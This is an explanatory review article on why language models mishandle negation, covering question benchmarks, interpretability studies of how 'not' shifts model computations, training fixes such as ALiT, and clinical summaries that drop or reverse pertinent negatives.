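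Models still made this mistake when the text gave them the facts. In SynthWorlds, one of the two sets about invented people, no model changed more than 43% of its correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 35%. Models can't have memorised these people during training, so memorised facts such as Spain's capital don't explain all of the mistakes. However, SynthWorlds supplied only 840 of the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better on PhantomWiki, the other invented set, where it changed 67%.

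GPT-5.6 Luna also graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of answers from Gemma 3-12B, its judgments of whether an answer was a repeat matched the majority judgment of three human annotators 98% of the time. The self-grading probably matters little, because it is easy to judge whether two short answers are the same.

Truong and colleagues reported this weakness in 2023. They found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. NeQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from the same year, also tests negated questions, and Tan and Blanco (2026) still use it in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Larger models within a family now seem to do better. The three Gemma models in the table improve steadily with size, from 39% to 63%, but the largest still repeats more than a third of its correct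 answers.

### Why confidence makes repetition more likely

In the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that the more probable the original answer was (Madrid, for example), the more often the model repeated it under negation. The strength of this pattern varied from model to model.

Their explanation is that a "not" makes the original answer less likely without ruling it out, so a model that strongly favored that answer can still give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "not" makes Madrid 100 times less likely relative to every other city. A model that gave Madrid 60% and Paris 5% will now answer Paris, because 0.6 is less than 5. A model that gave Madrid 99% and Paris 0.1% will still answer Madrid, because 0.99 is more than 0.1.

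Models also have default answers. If a model tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that is *not* a given country's capital, it will usually be right for Spain and wrong for France. Gemma 3-12B changed 53% of its answers when the original answer differed from its default, but only 34% when the two were the same.

The explanation fits the data but is not proven. A training method that requires a bigger push when the model is more confident in its answer reduced repetition. However, the researchers looked for one likely cause, stronger retrieval of the original fact in the cases that failed, and did not find it in any of the four models they examined.

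Whatever the cause, this pattern is a problem for anyone who uses a model's confidence as a safety filter. A system that showed only the model's highest-confidence answers would keep the questions on which the model is most likely to ignore a "not".

### Is it a fair question?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" A listener might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid", and a model could be doing the same. Yoon and colleagues did not rule this out. They had the questions checked for grammar and meaning but told the grader to disregard naturalness, and the benchmark includes questions such as "What is never the capital of India?" They also did not put the questions to people, so there is no human repetition rate to compare with.

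The test is lenient because the question has so many right answers, but that also makes the question useless as a request for information, so a listener would suspect a mistake.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of two fixed words, one right and one wrong. The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one, where chance is 50%. Since only one of the two words was right, having many possible answers does not explain the failure. In at least 95% of the sentence pairs, the "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction, but often not far enough to make the right word more probable, as the confidence explanation predicts.

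*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models to agree or disagree with sentences that people might say. Open models disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, which amounts to endorsing the robbery. When the sentence was "They should rob the store", they endorsed it only 29% of the time. Commercial models were far less affected.

A missed "not" seems to explain those numbers, but a model that simply disagrees with any sentence about robbery would reject both versions and could produce much the same result. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, show how common such biases are. They asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on "yes" questions or on "no" questions, whichever was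 lower, so a model that always says "no" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 beat random guessing, and the bias appeared even without a negation.

Accuracy also depended on how the question expressed the negation, with gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that meant the same thing. Ordinary English usage may explain some of this. "Is it not likely that she'll recover?" usually invites a "yes", so a model that agrees has arguably understood the speaker, even though the logic test marks it wrong. Hasan and colleagues therefore used wordings such as "Is it false that" for most of their negated questions.

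The Madrid question is odd, which is a good reason not to expect 40% or 50% repetition on real users' questions. But models also fail on ordinary sentences with a single right answer, so the oddness doesn't fully explain the failures. Current commercial models still need to be tested on natural, important questions that have one answer, such as a nurse asking "Which of the two is she not allergic to?"

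### Knowing the fact and missing the question

A model could answer a negated question incorrectly because it never found the relevant fact, rather than because it missed the negation. To separate these causes, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, supplied a passage and asked about it with and without a negation. One passage describes Jimi Hendrix setting his guitar on fire at the Monterey Pop festival. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did *not* do it.

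They call this "negation blindness" and measure it as the share of all questions for which the model answers the positive version correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated version. The table gives results for two of their four formats, free answers and four-option multiple choice.

| Model | Free answer: positive right | Free answer: repeated | Four options: positive right | Four options: repeated |
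|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 89.3% | 43.0% | 94.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87.9% | 34.3% | 95.2% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.7% | 27.8% | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84.8% | 26.1% | 96.9% | 34.0% |

To compare this with the answer change rate, we divide by the share of questions the model got right. ChatGPT-3.5 got 89.3% right and repeated its answer on 43.0%, or 48% of those it got right, so its answer change rate was about 52%. Llama 3.1-8B's rate is 61%, more than double the 28.9% that Yoon and colleagues report for it. The two teams used different questions and settings, and only some of Yoon's questions came with a text. The large difference suggests that the rate depends on both the model and the questions, and that nobody should quote it as a fixed property of the model.

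In the four-option questions, three of the four options are correct. If the choices for who did not burn his guitar are Hendrix and three other people, a random guess is right 75% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B was right 31% of the time and Mistral-7B 33%, and neither ChatGPT-3.5 nor Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 75%. All four models chose the one wrong option more often than random guessing would. But people expect multiple-choice questions to have exactly one right answer, and Hendrix is the only option that stands out, so here too a model might have treated the "not" as a misprint.

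Repetition was highest for the most famous answers. Kim and colleagues sorted the questions into quarters by how often people view the Wikipedia page for the answer. For Llama 3.1-8B, repetition was about 31 points higher in the most-viewed quarter than in the least-viewed. If models are more confident about famous facts, this is the same confidence effect, in a test that supplied the source.

Within model families, larger models did better, but the gains were small relative to the increase in size. Repetition in free answers fell from 47% of questions for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 38% for the 72-billion-parameter version, which is 24 times the size.

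All of these are failures to understand the question. The model can find Hendrix in the passage, and the passage contains no negated fact that the model needs to retain.

### Does it help to let the model reason?

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice the "not". Yoon and colleagues don't report the reasoning setting for any of their eight models, so Claude Sonnet 5 may have scored 60.3% with or without reasoning. That difference matters a good deal for what the score means in practice. Zhou and colleagues' experiment didn't allow any reasoning, because it compared the probabilities of the next word.

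Reasoning may improve results. Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on the main set of Bao and colleagues' logic puzzles, whose prompts explained how to interpret "not". It can evidently follow a negation when the prompt draws attention to it, even if it does not always do so with a short question.

Kim and colleagues found that asking four older models to think step by step reduced repetition in all of them, averaged over the four question formats. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, from 40.8% to 29.0%, and ChatGPT-3.5 least, from 39.8% to 34.8%. In the yes/no format, however, ChatGPT-3.5's repetition rose from 30.9% to 35.4%.

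One of its transcripts shows a model stating a negation in its reasoning but failing to apply it. The task was to fill the gap in a sentence about a Swedish actress who "didn't win" an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The model identified Ingrid Bergman as the winner and correctly noted that the sentence was about someone who did not win, but still answered Ingrid Bergman.

Training a model to reason at length worked much better than asking it to. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, repetition in free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4%, while accuracy on the positive questions fell only from 88.8% to 86.0%. The trained model still repeated about one in five of its correct answers. In one example, it starts to name the footballer who was sent off, then writes "But wait" and notes that the question asks who was *not* sent off. OpenAI's o1, an early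 reasoning model, showed a smaller gain, repeating itself on 35.1% of questions, against 43.0% for ChatGPT-3.5.

### Do warnings in the prompt help?

The easiest remedy would be to add a line to the prompt telling the model to watch for negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tested four added lines on a task in which a model had to label statements true or false. One line warned about negation and distracting nonsense, and another was a warning that listed words such as "not", "no" and "never". The other two told the model that it was an expert in linguistics or in negation.

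| Model | No addition | Warning: distractors | Warning: list of words | Linguist persona | Negation-expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Base | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Granite 3.0-2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |

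The largest gain is 3.2 points, for Granite, a small IBM model. All four additions made Qwen1.5-1.8B worse, and telling Qwen2.5-14B that it was an expert lowered its score by more than two points. The order of the sentences could matter about as much as their content. Putting the distractor warning before the question instead of after it raised Qwen1.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 62.6%.

Barreto and Jana also report a much bigger improvement on negated statements that contain a distractor, an unrelated word that makes the sentence misleading. Granite's accuracy on these rose from 7.2% to 32.4% when the prompt listed the negation words. But 7.2% is far below chance on a true/false question, which suggests that Granite was giving nearly all of them the same label. GPT-2 Large scored 86% on the same items but got only half of the whole set right, so its high score is hard to attribute to skill.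 Listing the negation words may mostly have changed how often Granite answered "true" rather than how well it read the sentences. Granite's overall accuracy rose by only 2.5 points with that prompt.

Worked examples in the prompt were no more dependable. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 eight examples and found that using only positive questions, rather than only negated ones, increased repetition by 10.5 points in the yes/no format but reduced it by 5.7 points in the gap-filling format.

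Their most successful remedy without training was to have three models debate before giving a final answer, which reduced average repetition to 24.5%, compared with 39.8% to 47.4% for the same models individually. A simple majority vote gave 46.5%, no better than most of the models individually, as expected when models share a mistake. Debate requires every model to generate several rounds of text, which is a lot of text to generate just to read one word correctly.

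### When the "not" is in the source text

A negation in the source text poses a different problem from one in the question. The question may be ordinary, but the model has to keep track of which facts the source denies. Negation is common in the texts where this matters. Tan and Blanco cite a 2008 count that found it in over 13% of sentences in biomedical papers.

The experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues on the capital of Poland comes closest to isolating the problem. A model that has read that the capital is not London should never prefer London to Warsaw, because the text rules London out and the larger models know the right capital anyway. The researchers tried two passages of about 100 words each between the negated sentence and the question, one made up of true statements about other capitals and one about plant-cell biology.

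| Pythia model | Text in between | Chose London after "is London" | Chose London after "is not London" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | None | 29% | 9% | 20 points |
| | Biology | 93% | 64% | 29 points |
| | Other capitals | 41% | 20% | 21 points |
| 12 billion parameters | None | 51% | 9% | 42 points |
| | Biology | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| | Other capitals | 31% | 19% | 12 points |

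In the table, London stands for whichever wrong city the sentence named. For the larger model, the text in between weakened the effect of the "not", and similar statements weakened it far more than unrelated prose did.

The smaller model shows why the drop alone can mislead. After the biology paragraph, it chose the denied city 64% of the time, up from 9%, even though its drop grew from 20 points to 29, which on its own would suggest better handling of the "not". The paragraph had made the model rely more on whatever city the sentence mentioned, and the "not" offset only part of that. Six of the seven Pythia sizes preferred the denied city more than half the time after the biology paragraph, compared with three when there was no text in between.

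The results are a reason to worry that denials fade in long documents, but they don't establish it, because 100 words is not a long document and the Pythia models have had no training in following instructions. The biology paragraph also had inconsistent effects. When the sentence *affirmed* the wrong capital, the same paragraph made some newer models rely on that sentence less, by 28 points for Qwen3-4B. The choice between a denied city and the true one is reported only for Pythia, so it is still unclear how distance affects a denial in a 2026 model.

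The capital test could also make a model look better at retaining denials than it would be with a patient note. A model that ignores the sentence about London can still answer "Warsaw" from what it learned in training, but if it ignores "not allergic to penicillin" in a note, it has no other source for that fact.

CondaQA, a reading benchmark from 2022, is closer to ordinary use. Its questions ask what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and it repeats them with the passage reworded, with the scope of the negation changed, and with the negation removed. A model has to retain the negation and work out what it implies, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at either step. Models score much lower when they have to answer a question correctly for every version of the passage. In the results that Tan and Blanco list, RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, answered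 54.1% of the questions correctly but got every version in a group right only 13.6% of the time. In their own experiments, Tan and Blanco tested no models larger than 3 billion parameters.

Models can mishandle negation even when rewriting a single sentence. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT was told to remove the negation from a sentence containing "can't" and changed the word to "cannot".

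The most useful finding for long documents is probably the difference between the two kinds of intervening text. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a hundred words about plant cells reduced the effect of the "not" by six points, while a hundred words about other capitals reduced it by thirty. Medical records are full of passages like the second kind, which list allergies, drugs or findings in nearly the same words, some affirmed and some denied. If newer models share this weakness, they would be more likely to miss the "not" in "not allergic to penicillin" in the middle of a long allergy list than in a page of unrelated notes.

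## Why would a model lose a "not"?

A model usually loses a "not" because the word has too little influence on the answer, rather than because the model fails to process it. Researchers who have examined the inner workings of open models agree that the word changes the computation early on, but they disagree about why the change so often fails to reach the answer. Their experiments partly explain why a model repeats "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They explain much less about why a summary leaves out a penicillin denial, because none of them tested free recall.

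### Looking inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's "attention" to a token is the weight it gives that token. Components called neurons then process each token's list separately. The list at the last token of the prompt determines the next word, so a "not" can affect the answer only if its influence reaches that position.

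Researchers use activation patching to trace how a "not" affects a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ only in the "not", copy some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, and check how much its preferred answer changes. If it changes, those values account for some of the effect of the "not". The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

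### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" affects the answer in Gemma 3-12B, using questions for which the model had correctly switched to another answer. They measured how far each patch moved the model's preference between the two answers, as a percentage of the whole effect of the "not". Patching the direct link from "not" to the last token moved the preference by only 1.3%. Patching the link from "not" to the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") moved it by 15.1%, with the strongest effect in layers 8 to 11. Those words in turn influenced the last token in layers 22 to 25, where patching moved the preference by 21.9%.

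The "not" therefore seems to first change how the model represents "the capital of", and that change reaches the last token. Other words in the prompt passed on just as much of the effect, so this isn't the only route.

At the last token, the "not" shifts the model's internal numbers in much the same direction whatever the topic. The researchers averaged this shift over many questions and subtracted it from the numbers for new ones. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer, such as "Madrid", in up to 48.6% of cases. Questions about cities, sports and people all share this direction, so it can't specify a replacement such as "Paris", and the model must choose one afterwards.

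The evidence from the other models was weaker. At the layers chosen for comparison, removing the direction raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3-4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B, but made no difference in Llama 3.1-8B. An earlier layer worked somewhat better in Llama, so the signal may be elsewhere in that model.

In Gemma's later layers, some heads attend less to "Spain", from which the model would otherwise retrieve "Madrid". One head's attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small set of neurons then favours particular cities, such as Paris. These neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whichever answer the question rules out, which would explain a model's default answers.

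According to the human research that Yoon and colleagues cite, a person first thinks of Madrid, then uses that thought to work out what to exclude. They argue that the model has no such step and relies on these shifts being big enough.

When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. The head's attention to "Spain" falls only to 17.2%. To repair these failures, the researchers doubled the effect of the "not" on 256 of the neurons and blocked what five heads copied from words like "Spain". This fixed 42.4% of the failures in Gemma 3-12B, so weak correction is part of the cause, but the model still repeated the other 57.6% of the answers.

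### A sound mechanism and a rival shortcut

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) studied the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that models have components that handle negation correctly, but that components in later layers override them through what the researchers call a shortcut. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", late attention heads promote words that usually go with "amphibian", so the model may answer "frog".

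To test the idea, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last token could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated sentences rose from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1-8B. The smallest gain among the six models was 7.8 percentage points, for Qwen2.5. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and the reported gains are slightly inflated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they reported results on.

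The shortcut seems to form early in training. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers publish versions from partway through training. Across these versions, its accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. A model would show this pattern if it learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to override the association.

The components that work correctly mostly build a positive equivalent of the negated phrase. Information about the "not" reaches the end of the phrase by about the fourth layer. Attention heads in the middle layers then pass on something like "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers found words related to the negated phrase's meaning among the most promoted words in over 80% of prompts, and the negated idea itself among the most suppressed in over 30%. Both figures are generous,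 because a prompt counted if one related word appeared in any of nine layers, but the same rule applied to each.

The other ICML paper, *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), studied factual statements in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Its conclusions are closer to those of Yoon and colleagues. It found that the "not" first merges with the relation (such as "capital of"), reaches the last token in the middle-to-late layers, and then reduces attention to the subject.

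| | Yoon and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | *How Language Models Compute Negation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the "not" goes first | Words naming the kind of answer | The phrase it negates | The relation |
| What changes the answer | Weaker retrieval of the original answer and a favoured alternative | Mainly a positive equivalent, with some suppression | Largely reduced attention to the subject |
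| Why it fails | The correction is too weak, or favours the answer it should exclude | A late shortcut overrides it | It depends on changes at several stages |

In all three accounts, the "not" merges with nearby content early and reaches the last token through the middle layers. The difference in the first row may come from the prompts. "Not an amphibian" names the thing it negates, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid.

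The disagreement about failure matters more because the two explanations call for different repairs. If a shortcut overrides a sound mechanism, removing the shortcut should be enough. If the mechanism doesn't use Madrid to decide what to avoid, the model needs a stronger or different one. Zhou and colleagues' repair removed between 18% and 38% of the errors, depending on the model, and Yoon and colleagues' repair removed 42% of the repetitions in Gemma 3-12B. The tests were different, but neither explanation accounts for most of the failures, and both could be right.

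The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. A head that fetches "Madrid" from "Spain" behaves much like one that fetches "frog" from "amphibian". However, blocking what five such heads copied from "Spain" reduced repetition only from 100% to 94.9%, while Zhou and colleagues silenced every head in the later layers. Testing both repairs on the same model and questions would show how much the explanations overlap.

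### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that the "not" already causes in these scores and enlarges it:

**target = original + β × (negated − original)**

"Original" and "negated" are the untrained model's logits for the question without and with the "not". With β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. The method looks for the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other token beats the original answer by at least α × m, where m is the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the question without the "not". The researchers set α to 1, so the new answer has to lead by at least as much as the original answer did.

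The method changes the scores a lot only where the model was confident. In an invented example, the ordinary question gives Madrid a score of 10 and Paris 4, a lead of 6. The "not" lowers Madrid to 7 and raises Paris to 6, so the model still answers "Madrid". With β = 2.4, Madrid drops to 2.8 and Paris rises to 8.8, which gives Paris the required lead of 6. If Paris had started at 8, the "not" alone would have put it ahead by 3, more than the original lead of 2, and the method would have left the target unchanged.

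Training then minimises:

**loss = KL(trained model's answer to the negated question ‖ target) + λ × drift on ordinary questions**

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term penalises the model for changing its answers to questions without a "not", and λ, set to 4, controls the weight of that penalty. The researchers capped β at 20, so some very confident answers may not reach the full margin.

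They trained Gemma 3-12B on one of their six question sets, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a sample alternative. Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the sample alternative to the original answer.

| | Untrained | ALiT | Supervised fine-tuning | Unlikelihood | DPO |
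|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, PopQA | 58.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Answer changed, other five sets | 46.9% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 99.2% |
| New answer of the right kind, other five sets | 96.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 57.7% | 52.6% |
| Answer diversity, other five sets | 80.1% | 76.3% | 39.1% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Average on general ability tests | 78.0% | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 77.4% |

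Answer diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one. The table shows why a high answer change rate isn't enough. DPO almost eliminated repetition, but nearly half of its new answers on the other five sets were the wrong kind of answer. Supervised fine-tuning kept the right kind of answer but often gave the same few answers. ALiT lowered diversity by about four points and general ability by less than half a point.

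It helped least when the model's default answer was the one it had to avoid. In those cases the answer change rate rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 18.8%. All these results come from one model and short questions with many acceptable answers. The researchers did not test whether the trained model keeps a denial when it summarises a document.

### When the "not" is in a statement

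A patient note puts the "not" in a statement, and the model has to compare that statement with whatever a reader later asks. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied this comparison in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They gave the models one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and then a claim to mark as true, false or impossible to determine. They proposed that the models combine two pieces of information:

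**result = m × p(statement) × p(claim)**

The value of p is +1 for an affirmed sentence and −1 for a negated one. The value of m is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. If the note says "not allergic to penicillin" and the claim is "allergic to penicillin", the result is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim is about aspirin, m is 0, so the result is 0 with or without the "not".

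With three statements, Qwen3-8B answered 98.9% of the items correctly and Phi-4 Mini answered 89.4%. One part of the model's internal numbers seemed to record whether the two polarities (affirmed or negated) agreed. The researchers replaced that part with numbers from a prompt where the relation was the opposite. When both prompts contained a matching event, this reversed the answer more than 99% of the time. A separate part controlled whether the model treated the events as matching.

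The models thus represent an event at least partly separately from whether it happened. A model could in principle keep "allergic to penicillin" but lose the "not", producing a polarity reversal. But Qwen3-8B hardly ever made that mistake here, and the researchers had chosen models that could do the task. Four of the seven they tried scored below 60% on items where the events didn't match.

Natural sentences were harder. One test used groups of four items that varied whether the statement and the claim were negated. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the items right, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. Doing well on "John did not visit PlaceA" doesn't guarantee doing well on a real note.

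### People seldom write down what is not the case

Another explanation lies in the training text. People rarely write "lions don't live in the ocean", because readers already know it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested how this might affect the models of the time in *Say What You Mean!*. They gave a model keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean" and asked for a true sentence, then separately asked "Do lions live in the ocean?"

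Models often answered "no" when asked whether lions live in the ocean, but wrote "Lions live in the ocean." With ten worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, correctly answered 84.7% of the questions about false combinations but wrote a correctly negated sentence for only 61.4% of them. It wrote correct sentences for 88.9% of the true combinations. The gap was smaller for the early ChatGPT, which got 85.7% of the questions and 78.4% of the sentences right.

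Three of the best models did worst on false combinations whose words often appear together in ordinary text. For instance, given "worm" and "bird", models tended to write that worms can eat birds. This resembles the frog shortcut, but the evidence here comes from the models' outputs.

The evidence that scarcity causes the problem is less direct. When the researchers added more negated examples to the prompt, InstructGPT wrote more correct denials without getting worse at affirmations. This shows that examples can offset the tendency, but the researchers did not change the training text, so they could not show that it was the cause. Denials of things that nobody would have suspected are rare, but negation in general is common. Chen and colleagues cite a count in which 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general text contain a negation.

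That limits how well this explanation fits a patient note. Clinicians routinely write "no known allergies", and the note itself states that the patient has no penicillin allergy, so the model doesn't need to have learned this in training. The model's tendency to repeat familiar word pairs seems more relevant. If "allergic" and "penicillin" often appear together in the training text, a model might join them without the "not", but that would reverse the fact rather than omit it.

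### Stored but hard to recall

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name or date, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two direct and two reverse. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig (direct) and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (reverse).

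The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 26% to 34% of them without writing out reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly.

The comparison between directions avoids this problem. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple choice, where models only had to recognise the answer, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap from nine points to two.

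The study's result resembles the one about lions because in both cases a model handled a fact correctly when the prompt supplied the answer to check, and did worse when it had to produce the answer itself. The study did not cover negation, and its facts came from training rather than from a supplied text, but a model could omit a penicillin denial from an open-ended answer in the same way.

### Which mechanism could cause an omission?

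The shortcut and the weak correction can explain reversals and missed negations in questions, but not why a fact disappears. If a "not" has too little effect, the model will treat "not allergic to penicillin" more like "allergic to penicillin". It should then mention penicillin about as often as it would mention a real allergy, and sometimes wrongly say the patient is allergic.

A better possible explanation is that the "not" works too well. In the Madrid experiments, a successful negation reduced attention to "Spain". If the "not" in a patient note similarly reduced later attention to "penicillin", the summary might omit the whole fact. But those experiments measured attention to the subject of a negated question just before a short answer, not attention to a denied fact while a model writes a summary.

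Capuano and colleagues suggest something similar for negation-induced forgetting, that models may give "lower attention weights" to information in the context of negation. They did not test this. Two of their three models were closed, so they could not inspect the attention weights, and the open one showed no such forgetting. The suggestion also does not fit their experiment well, because the fact at risk of being forgotten there was affirmed.

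Lower attention would not be sufficient evidence anyway, because a head can attend much less to a word without changing the output much. When Yoon and colleagues restored what the head with the large drop in attention normally copied from "Spain", the model's preference moved only 0.8% of the way back towards the original answer.

Doan and colleagues describe a comparison that starts with a claim, but a request for everything in the note doesn't supply one. Their result explains how a model can correctly answer a direct question about penicillin, but it doesn't predict whether the model will mention penicillin without being asked.

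The difference between stored and recallable facts fits omission best, since Li and Wang's models also left out items they could still list on request. But this explanation applies to affirmed facts too, so it doesn't by itself explain why models would omit denials more often. Models may have learned from human writing that denials are less worth mentioning, in which case a model could read every "not" correctly and still leave most of them out.

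Patching could help separate these explanations. Researchers could run the model on two notes that differ only in the "not" before "allergic to penicillin", copy the internal numbers for those words from one run into the other, and measure how likely the summary is to mention penicillin at all. If the copied "not" made a mention less likely, they could trace whether it reduced attention to "penicillin" or affected a later step that selects what to include.

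## Do summaries drop or reverse negated facts?

Summaries both drop and reverse negated facts. Clinicians who checked AI-written notes have found some that left out a patient's denial of allergies, reported negative examinations as positive, or recorded real symptoms as absent. But no published study seems to have counted the negated and affirmed facts in the source texts, so we can't calculate a loss rate for either kind or tell whether negated facts are lost more often.

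### Why a summary might leave out a denial

A summary has to leave out most of its source, and it often makes sense to cut negated facts when summarizing news because readers mostly want to know what happened. Cutting them from a patient note would do more damage. Models may pick up this habit from human writing, but that is only a guess.

There is better evidence that a model can rate something as important but give it less weight in practice. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of how important a question was with the importance inferred from their behaviour. One question was how a trial's treatment group compared with its control group. Models rated it 4.6 out of 5, close to the human rating of 5.0, but their behaviour implied only 3.2. The answer to that question is sometimes a negated fact, such as "the drug made no difference",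 but the ratings don't separate those cases from the rest.

Some medical software has discarded denials on purpose. *NegBio* (2017) describes a tool that finds negations in radiology reports and was used to remove negated and uncertain findings, leaving only positive ones. That makes sense for a search, since someone looking for cases of pneumonia doesn't want every report that reads "no pneumonia", but it would ruin many summaries. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (2018) includes an X-ray report for a swollen, painful ankle. The report notes no fracture, bone lesion or fluid in the joint, and describes everything else as normal. Without those denials, a doctor couldn't tell from the report whether the ankle was broken. The same paper cites older research in which more than half of referring physicians read only a report's short closing summary.

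Doctors call a fact like the absence of a fracture a pertinent negative, meaning a symptom or finding whose recorded absence matters to a diagnosis or treatment. Medicine is the clearest place to test summaries for lost or reversed negatives because doctors usually ask about pertinent negatives aloud. A transcript of the consultation therefore contains both the question and the answer, and other doctors can judge whether the note needed to include the negative.

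A summary can also shorten a list of denials without losing any. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports finding by finding, treats an organ described as "normal" or "unremarkable" as free of every abnormality. A specific denial such as "no hydronephrosis" (a kidney swollen with trapped urine) doesn't rule out a growth in the same kidney. By these rules, a summary that reads "normal brain scan" keeps the patient note's "no bleeding", but one that reads "no fracture" loses it.

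### Fifty-six "negations" in 450 notes

The most detailed count of errors is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, with actors as patients. They ran 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts, and produced 450 notes.

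Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also marked as an omission any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

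| | Count | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 84 |
| Omitted sentences | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 286 |

The team divided the 191 hallucinations into 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 cases of mixed-up context and 20 invented causes. Negations made up about 30% of the hallucinations and 0.43% of all note sentences. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was about one negation for every eight notes.

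These totals combine all 18 experiments, including versions the team rejected, so they are not error rates for any particular system. One rejected version produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The total of 450 notes also appears to include those from Experiment 17, which clinicians wrote for comparison. The experiments reused the same consultations, so 450 notes provide much less evidence than 450 separate consultations would. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may do better or worse.

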